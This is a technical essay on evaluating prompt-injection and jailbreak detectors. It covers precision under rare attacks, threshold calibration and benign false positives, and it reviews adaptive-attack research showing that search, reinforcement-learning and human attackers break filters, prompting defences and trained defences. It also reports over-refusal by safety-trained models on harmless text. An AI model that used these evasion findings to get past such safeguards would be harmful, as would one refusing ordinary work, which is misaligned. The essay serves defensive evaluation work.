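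Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificial worst case of drift and leave it as an open problem. Piet and colleagues state that they assume the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't write jailbreaks to get around it. This assumption is plausible for a detector that protects one company's mailbox, because attackers who send the same injection to thousands of companies may never notice that detector. The assumption is not plausible for a filter on a popular chatbot, because people will start trying to get past it on the day it is released. A temporal holdout will then overestimate the share of attacks the filter catches.

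## Benign data, base rates and thresholds

A detector that quarantines every email catches all the attacks in any split. A detection rate therefore means little without a false positive rate, which depends on the benign emails in the test data. If those emails are easier to recognise as benign than the mail the assistant will receive, the company will expect too few false alarms. It may also set the threshold (the score above which the detector flags an email) too low, and report a detection rate that it can't maintain once complaints from staff force it to raise the threshold.

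### From error rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence, the share of inputs that are attacks. Let d be the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N inputs, the detector correctly flags πdN attacks and wrongly flags (1 − π)fN benign inputs, so

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the company receives a million emails a month, of which 100 are injections (one in 10,000), and the detector catches 95 of them.

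| False positive rate | Benign emails flagged per month | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

Catching all 100 injections instead of 95 would raise the middle figure only to 9.1%. When attacks are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example was a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that security staff would stop paying attention to them.

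A detector with low precision can still be useful. At a 1% false positive rate, the company quarantines about 105 harmless emails for every injection it stops. That may be a good trade if a flagged email only waits a minute for a second, slower check, but a very bad one if the email is never delivered.

A test set that is half attacks hides the problem, because the same detector would have a precision of 99% on it. Accuracy can be just as misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which entrants attacked an email assistant. Only 0.8% of the submissions in one phase and 0.3% in the other fully succeeded, so a program that predicted failure every time would be more than 99% accurate.

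*TESSERACT*'s rule that test data should contain a realistic share of malware helps with this, but attackers can change that share at any time. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious injections on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The same rise in the company's mail would lift precision from 8.7% to 11.1% with no change in the detector. If somebody sent the company 9,900 copies of an obvious injection and the detector caught them all, precision would be 91%, although the detector would still miss the same five injections. It is safer to report d and f separately, then calculate precision for several plausible values of π.

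### What AUC leaves out

The AUC equals the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it, so a detector could catch nothing at those rates and still have an AUC of 0.99. The AUC also counts thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that would quarantine half the company's mail.

Plotting detection against false positives can still mislead when attacks are rare. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give an artificial example with 100 benign inputs for every attack. The curve looks excellent, with 99% detection at a 1% false positive rate, but the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They recommend reporting precision and recall, and calculating the AUC only up to a false positive rate that the operator could tolerate.

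Detection rates are more useful when reported at a low, stated false positive rate. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1% because they expected benign requests to vastly outnumber injections. Their own detector caught 65.3% of injections, and the best earlier one caught 9.4%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, even their detector would have a precision of only about 6%.

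### Choosing the threshold before the test

A threshold that somebody tuned on the test data is a form of leakage, and Arp and colleagues list it among their ten common pitfalls. Choosing a separate threshold for each test set is also unrealistic. Mail arrives mixed and unlabelled, so the company can't look up which benchmark an email resembles and switch to the threshold that worked best there. (Goehausen and Sousa's evaluation of Gate avoids this by using one threshold throughout.)

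Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compares fifteen prompt-injection detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, with a threshold chosen on the same benign data used in the test. Liu acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a real deployment has to choose its threshold in advance. The resulting detection rates are reasonable for comparing how well the detectors separate the two classes, but they are too high to use as forecasts of performance in deployment.

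The correct order is:

1. Fit the detector and choose its settings on the training and validation data.
2. Decide how many false alarms are affordable. If staff can check 1,000 emails out of a million, the target is 0.1%.
3. Collect separate benign mail for calibration, of the kind the detector will screen. Set the threshold so that the detector flags the target share of it, then leave the threshold alone.
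4. Test on benign sources and attacks that played no part in the earlier steps, all at that one threshold. Report the false positive rate for each benign source next to the detection rate for each attack family.

One way to get the unseen sources for step 4 is to hold out whole benign datasets, as Fomin did. If the false positive rate is too high, the company can recalibrate, but it then needs fresh benign mail for the next test.

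Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate takes a lot of benign data, and so does testing it. If the company sets its threshold at the highest score among 1,000 benign emails, the true false positive rate still has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. If a detector flags none of 900 benign test emails, the upper 95% confidence bound on its true false positive rate is 0.33%. At that rate, its precision in the example above would be 2.8%.

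A threshold is also specific to one trained model. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best validation threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs of the same detector that differed only in random seed. F1 hardly changed over much of that range, so small random differences between runs determined which threshold scored highest. The company should therefore recalibrate after each retraining.

### From curated prompts to real users

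*Beyond AUROC* measures what happens when a threshold set on one benign source is used on another. It tests four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. MTK uses the bank of 1,600 examples, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states, and a linear probe applies logistic regression to the model's activations. It also tests a simpler detector that flags text with improbable sequences of words. The tests cover four language models and twelve attack families. The benign prompts come from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain real users' prompts.

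With thresholds set to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts, the false positive rate on ToxicChat was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model. The same was true of WildChat. A sample of 200 is small enough that chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. These are the results for the linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

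| Language model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (5%) | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

A developer who used only Dolly for the benign half would have reported that the probe catches about 95% of attacks on Llama-2 while flagging 5% of benign prompts. With real users' prompts as the benign half, the probe catches 70.5% of the same attacks while still flagging 5% of benign prompts.

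Part of the reason is that Dolly also supplied some of the benign examples used to train the probe and build MTK's bank, so Dolly prompts get unusually low scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and the word-sequence detector also exceeded 5% on all four models. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still imperfectly.

Calibrating the threshold on real users' prompts sets the false positive rate and shows which attack families a detector catches poorly. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for SAA, the family with an optimised suffix, but caught only 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, compared with all of them at 7.6%. Nearly all the SAA prompts had scores just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate, which the AUC cannot show. With a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors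 caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model, even though average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

The released SAA prompts all share one request, so *Beyond AUROC* also rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests. At the 5% setting, MTK caught 11.2% of the new prompts on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3, 1.8% on Vicuna and 99.9% on Mistral. Removing the suffixes raised detection to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on those models the suffixes were hiding the requests from MTK. Some of the new prompts may not work as jailbreaks, because nobody re-optimised the suffixes for the new requests. The simple word-sequence detector caught every prompt in the original SAA set on three of the four models, even at the 1% setting, which is a good reason to run it alongside the others.

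### Confident misses under a change of attack type

Biswas tested three detectors with fixed thresholds: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. At its threshold, each detector flagged 1% of the benign prompts in a collection of direct injections. The other tests used jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails and tables. Some of the hidden instructions insert scams or misinformation, and others hijack the answer, for example by making the assistant reply in code or emoji.

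The larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of the hidden scams and misinformation, but it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to meet the target of flagging 1% of harmless documents, the model caught 32% of the scams and misinformation.

No threshold would have worked for ProtectAI v2. Its AUC on the hidden instructions was between 0.42 and 0.44, so harmless documents tended to score higher than attacks, and at a 1% false positive rate it missed at least 98% of the attacks. It needs different training. Biswas also asked a general language model to judge the same texts. That model missed 80.5% of the attacks, but it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents and its AUC was 0.909, so a lower threshold would help.

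The detectors gave the attacks they missed very low attack probabilities, but as Biswas points out, low thresholds partly guarantee this. The larger Prompt Guard's threshold was 0.004, so any attack it missed must have had a probability below 0.4%. Stronger evidence is that the missed attacks' average probabilities were between a half and a thirtieth of the threshold, so sending borderline emails to a person would recover few of them. On two small language models, the attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often (38–44%) as those they caught (37–46%).

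The usual calibration error hides this. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the inputs it gives a 10% attack probability are attacks. The error averages the gaps between predicted and actual shares over all inputs. The test on hidden scams and misinformation had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so attacks scored near zero can add at most 60/838, or 0.072, to the error, even if the detector misses every one. The larger Prompt Guard's error on this test was 0.062, which is low but doesn't show that it detects the attacks.

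Biswas calculates an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. This is one minus the attacks' average score, so it isn't quite a measure of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated detector will give attacks low probabilities if they are rare and look like ordinary mail. But the error does show that a low score on a particular email is a poor reason to skip other safeguards.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

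Ordinary mail includes sentences such as "please ignore my previous message" and may include security newsletters that quote injections in full. When Google scanned web pages for prompt injections, many of the false positives were research papers, educational posts and security articles about the subject.

The standard test for this is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of injections. At the thresholds Biswas used, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of them and the two Prompt Guards flagged 19% and 13%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two newer models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none, while Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. A perfect score on 339 prompts is still compatible with a false positive rate of 0.9%, and a model that rarely flags anything would also score perfectly.

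Safety-trained models can have the same weakness. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one trigger word to a benign request raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words did not. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with a method called StruQ refused about 70% of harmless texts containing such words, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files. That test had only 61 texts, but the refusal rate is high enough to matter.

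Hard benign cases can cause most false positives even if they are uncommon. One detector in *PIDS-Bench* had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts, but it flagged 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that concerned security, instructions or how models behave. Suppose 2% of the company's mail resembles those harmless prompts, and the detector flags 31% of it and 0.1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is then about 0.7%, and precision falls from 8.7% to 1.3%.

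Moving the threshold wouldn't solve this. In one training run, the detector gave 32% of the hard benign prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9. For each of the three detectors trained on the benchmark, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public benign prompts. Training on extra hard benign examples nearly eliminated false positives on prompts written for the benchmark, but left the rate on the public ones far above 10%. Test splits therefore need to hold out benign sources as much as attack families, because a detector can learn the style of one collection of hard cases without learning to recognise harmless text.

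Detectors can also flag benign text that contains no suspicious words. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. There was no attacker and no language model, so every output was benign. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." an attack probability of 1.00.

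For an agent, one false alarm can stop a task. If each of k outputs has an independent chance f of being flagged, the share of tasks interrupted is 1 − (1 − f)^k. AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so the formula gives 71% for ProtectAI v2, close to the 69% Liu measured. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, about 40% of tasks with 50 outputs would be interrupted.

Detectors that raised many false alarms in one environment also tended to raise many in the other (rank correlation 0.67, where 1 means the same order in both). The correlation for detection rates at a 1% false positive rate was only 0.28. A company can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms by replaying its own routine tasks before release, even if it has no examples of the attacks it will face.

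## Making the attacks after the defence is fixed

All the splits described so far divide inputs that existed when the developer built the defence. Somebody has to attack the finished defence before its release to estimate how attackers will respond to it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, restricted only by the threat model. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to the evaluation of a model on its test data. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again on the new version.

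Attacks developed against one system are a poor test of another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack other language models in simulated office tasks, such as reviewing an expense claim. They then replayed 62 successful sequences of messages, unchanged, three times each against three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sequences succeeded again in 67.2% of trials against the model they were developed on and in 11.8% of trials against the other two. A company that replaced its model and tested the new one on attacks collected from the old one could therefore record a large improvement even if both were equally easy to attack.

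The results also depended on the direction of transfer. Sequences developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences developed on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

### Ten detectors of altered images

The case for adaptive testing comes largely from research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods of detecting such images. They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows its design and how it was trained, and the third also knows its parameters.

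One of the detectors is a handwritten-digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples, which it learns from samples. Carlini and Wagner trained it on images from their own attack, then used the same attack to alter test images so that they would fool the original, undefended network. The detector recognised 98.5% of them, which would be an excellent score in an ordinary held-out test.

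Carlini and Wagner then aimed the attack at the network that included the detector, and it succeeded every time. The average alteration was only 10% larger than without a detector. The attacker didn't need the defence's parameters. When Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the defence on separate data and attacked the copy, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew how it worked, although two made attacks on simple images noticeably harder. Many of the original evaluations relied on weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of attack images made with simple methods, but against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, it caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of natural images. Most of the original papers also failed to show that an attacker who knew about the detector couldn't evade it.

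Another detector relied on a spurious feature. Its developers had found that adversarial images of digits differ statistically from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where the pixels are almost always black in natural images and typical attacks leave faint marks. An attacker can leave the border alone. They found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial colour photographs, which have no such border.

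### Gradient masking

By 2018, more researchers were attacking their own defences, but many of the attacks failed because of *gradient masking*. The standard attack uses the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image increases the network's error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless, so the attack gets stuck even though adversarial examples still exist.

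Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were said to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for these cases that defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

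One of the six defences replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Its developers combined this with *adversarial training*, in which a network trains on attacks generated against itself, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less secure.

The developers' own results contained a warning. Images made to fool a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, which is lower than the 80% they measured when the attacker had full access. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the full-access attack must have been a poor one. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs of a broken attack:

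- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with access.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.

Most of these have counterparts for text. If a company's automated attack on its email detector does worse than a list of old injections, or does no better with ten times as many attempts, the company should check whether the attack is faulty before concluding that the detector works.

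Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of the two defences that didn't mask gradients. Both used forms of adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

### Adaptive attacks designed for another defence

By 2020, nearly all new defences against adversarial examples came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below its published figure. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and say they didn't select them based on how the attacks turned out.

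The re-evaluations needed no new attack techniques. A common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence and call it adaptive without changing it to suit the new defence.

Another fault concerned the *loss function*, the quantity that an attack tries to maximise. A good loss function is consistent, meaning that higher values correspond to stronger attacks. Some evaluations used an inconsistent one, so even a perfect search for its maximum could end with an image that the defence classified correctly, and more computing power would not help. In other evaluations, the attack targeted only part of the defence, or combined so many objectives that the search became hard. Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than the originals. They usually looked for the one or two components that provided most of the protection and concentrated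 on those.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. That conclusion is now weaker, since an attacking language model can read a description of the defence and adjust its strategy.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same critique to defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They argued that evaluation of these defences had become worse than it was for image defences a decade earlier, because developers mostly reused fixed lists of attacks or ran generic ones with limited resources.

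They tested twelve defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors.
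- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after it reads the suspicious text. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs.

Nasr and colleagues also used four classes of attacker, all of which propose attacks, score them, select the best and update their approach. Gradient attacks use the target model's internals, and Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on text. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a language model proposes an attack, receives a score and tries again, and training updates its weights to favour what worked. This model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The search attacks keep a pool of promising candidates, which one language model rewrites and another scores from 1 to 10.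 The fourth class was human attackers.

The table gives results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace for agents. The static attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The search had up to 800 queries for each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The percentages are shares of those combinations, except in the last column, which gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

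| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
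| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The first row shows that GPT-5 Mini, with no defence at all, resisted every static attack, so a developer who added any of these defences to it could have reported an attack success rate of 0%. The search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. On Gemini, the static scores put the seven defences in roughly the right order (rank correlation about 0.75), but they did not indicate how high the success rates would be under the search.

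PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. An adaptive test therefore also has to measure performance on ordinary tasks at the same settings. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the Hoeffding margin for 80 cases is about 15 points.

The results for the other five defences were similar. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks in tests that included some adaptive ones, but reinforcement learning also got past it.

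Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defences, which make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text so that an injection can't change the plan. These defences would have made most of the chosen attacks impossible, though they also limit the tasks an agent can do. The twelve failures are strong evidence against prompts, filters and training on known attacks, but they don't show that every design will fail.

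Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where adaptive attacks got past all eight defences they tested.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues collected the human attacks through a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their attempts. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

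The competition and the search overlapped in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the search ran only once on each, with results that vary a lot between runs, so these figures don't show that a typical person beats the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A fairer comparison would give the search hundreds of independent runs too.

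The competition also shows how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the rate per goal. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. MELON reduced the success rate per attempt about 28-fold, but some people's attacks still succeeded.

Success rates per submission are hard to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% without it. The detector probably did not help the attackers. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which raises the share of successful submissions. Some may also have practised on the undefended version first.

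### From one round to fifteen

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. Each of three models attacked all three, itself included, in 21 scenarios, five times per combination, for a total of 945 contests. The attacking model could see its earlier messages, the replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defending model started each round without memory of earlier ones. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of the permitted rounds.

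| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked nearly perfect in a one-round test. The success rates were still rising after 15 rounds, so with more rounds they could exceed those in the last row.

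Success could rise simply because the attacker has more chances. To check this, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which attackers had 15 attempts each, and only some could see their earlier attempts. Those that could succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the others succeeded in none. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but the difference is too large to be chance, so in those scenarios the attackers succeeded by learning about the defender.

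The choice of attacker mattered as much as the choice of defender. As an attacker, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its contests, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. A developer who tested Opus as a defender with only GPT-5.4 attacking would have measured an attack success rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.3% when Opus attacked itself. This may be partly because some models refuse to write certain attacks. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best one alone, in three times as many contests.

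These success rates are far below those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the tasks and models differ, and 15 rounds is a much smaller budget than 800 queries. Adaptive success rates are hard to interpret without the attack budget.

Adaptive tests can also show that a defence helps. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. With Opus as the attacker, the attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. This average doesn't show how much the effect varied between scenarios. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 contests to none when the attacker forged reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, but stayed at 18 of 45 when the attacker tried to extract a password.

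### A protocol

For the company with the email assistant, these lessons lead to the following procedure.

1. **Freeze the defence.** Record the versions of the detector and the assistant, the threshold, the instructions and what happens to a flagged email. Any later change to these requires a new test.
2. **State the threat model, the feedback and the budget.** Athalye and colleagues recommend that the attacker should at least know the design and the training method and be able to query the system. The company should also say whether the attacker sees the detector's score, only whether a message got through, or the assistant's actions, and how many attempts are allowed for each goal. Memory matters too. When the defending models in *Adaptive Adversaries* could remember earlier rounds, success fell from 57.4% to 31.5% with the same instructions to the attacker.
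3. **Choose attacks for this defence.** Read its description and code, guess which component provides most of the protection, and attack that component as well as the whole system. Use several kinds of attack, including automated search and people.
4. **Run the same attacks, with the same budget, on the system without the defence.** If an attack fails there too, its failure against the defence proves nothing. If it succeeds, the difference between the two rates is what the defence contributes.
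5. **Report success against effort.** Give the share of goals achieved after one attempt, ten, a hundred and so on, and also the share of attempts that succeeded.
6. **Check the successes by hand, along with a sample of the failures.** Then look for signs of a weak attack, such as a success rate that stops rising early.

In step 5, the company should combine the results of different attacks goal by goal. Suppose one attack achieves 60 of 100 goals and another achieves 50, including 30 that the first also achieves. An attacker who can use both achieves 80. Reporting only the better attack would understate the risk by 20 percentage points.

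Step 6 is necessary because automated scoring makes mistakes, and an attack that optimises a score will exploit them. In an early version of their attack on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues found that the attacker could get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, even though that score did not measure how well the defence worked. They checked all their final attacks manually.

The definition of success can also change the result. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in the 945 contests by their main criterion. Counting forbidden text anywhere in the output gives 152, but many of the extra cases only repeat text that the attacker had supplied, so the broader count isn't necessarily better. The 15-round rates also differ between their ICML abstract (8.3% to 19.0%) and the later paper (7.9% to 16.8%), probably because the scoring changed.

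The company can train the next version of its detector on the successful attacks, but then it can't use them to test that version.

### Are such attackers realistic?

A common objection is that these tests assume attackers whom few companies will ever face. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether real attackers need the unnoticeably small changes to images that the field studied. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a related point in the title of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Someone who sends fraudulent emails probably hasn't read the paper behind the detector and doesn't have the detector's parameters. If they send 800 versions of an injection to one company, somebody may notice.

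The usual reply is that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, since secrets leak. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how much computing power it takes to break. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

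Many of the attacks needed neither full information nor a huge budget, which answers part of the objection. Against MELON with Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge. Model Armor is proprietary, but the search still succeeded against it in 90% of cases on Gemini. For each of the seven defences on Gemini, the median successful search needed between 14 and 46 queries to find its first success. The people in the competition computed no gradients. However, the search received the detectors' scores, which many products don't reveal.

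The objection is stronger when it concerns how often a defence will fail in use. Most attackers may send one message and move on. Against them, a defence that stops 99% of first attempts is valuable even if a determined expert can get past it in an afternoon, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. An adaptive test doesn't measure what share of attackers are experts, so a worst-case success rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of injections in use will succeed.

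How many attempts the test should allow depends largely on whether attackers can practise unobserved. If the company uses a detector that anyone can download, such as Prompt Guard, an attacker can run thousands of attempts privately and send only the one that works, so a limit of 15 attempts would be artificial. If the detector is private, gives no feedback and blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, a low limit is reasonable, provided that the attacker can't easily open new accounts or practise on a similar detector. The company can report the full curve of success against effort, with and without knowledge of the design, so that readers who disagree about the attackers can each use the point that fits their assumptions.

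### When the attack fails

One successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken, and a high success rate in an adaptive test is firm evidence of weakness. A low success rate may only mean that the attackers weren't good enough, and even if every attack fails, the defence could still be breakable.

Carlini and Wagner came close to such a mistake with one detector, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. Their first attack aimed at this defence failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. When they looked into why, they found that the loss function was unsuitable for the search. With a different one, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A team that had stopped after the first attempt would have reported an effective defence. (It was still the best of the ten, because the attack needed alterations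 about five times as large on colour photographs, although people still couldn't see them.)

A long run of failures can also end suddenly. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the defence blocked the early attempts, which all scored low. Partway through training, the attacker found a few examples that partly worked and quickly improved them. With a smaller budget, the researchers would have measured a success rate near zero.

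A rough calculation shows how little one failure should change a developer's mind. Suppose that 90% of new defences of some kind are breakable, and that a testing team breaks a breakable defence half the time. If the team fails, the probability that this defence is breakable is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 82%

The test lowers the probability that the defence is breakable by only 8 points, from 90% to 82%. With a team that breaks 95% of breakable defences, it would fall to 31%. The initial 90% is an assumption, but a plausible one given the record of the defences above.

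A failed attack is better evidence that a defence works when the attacker is stronger. A developer can help demonstrate the attacker's strength by showing that the same team, with the same budget, broke comparable defences. Developers know their own defence best but have little incentive to break it, so it also helps to release the code and make the system easy for outsiders to query. Failed attacks by several teams are better evidence than failed attacks by one, as long as the teams try different ideas.

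## Keeping a test unseen when defenders adapt too

Developers adapt too, not just attackers. Whenever the email company changes its detector because of a test score, some information about the test data goes into the detector, even if nobody trains on those emails. After enough changes, the score partly measures how well the company has fitted the detector to its own test.

### The best of 100 equal defences

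Suppose the company builds 100 versions of its detector, each of which would catch exactly 80% of injections in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 attacks. Each score varies by chance around 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 87% on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one version reaches 85%. The company picks the version with the highest score, but it will catch about 80% of the next 200 attacks, like the other 99.

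Real versions of one detector miss many of the same attacks, so their scores are correlated and the bias is smaller. It still makes sense to choose by score, since some versions will be better than others, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose. The simplest remedy is a second set of 200 attacks that the company uses only on the chosen version.

With only one set, the company can widen its margin of error instead. For k defences that it fixed before looking at the test data, Hoeffding's bound gives

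ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 200 attacks and 95% confidence, the margin is 9.6 points for one defence, 14.4 points for 100 defences and 18.0 points for 10,000. It grows slowly because the number of defences appears only inside the logarithm.

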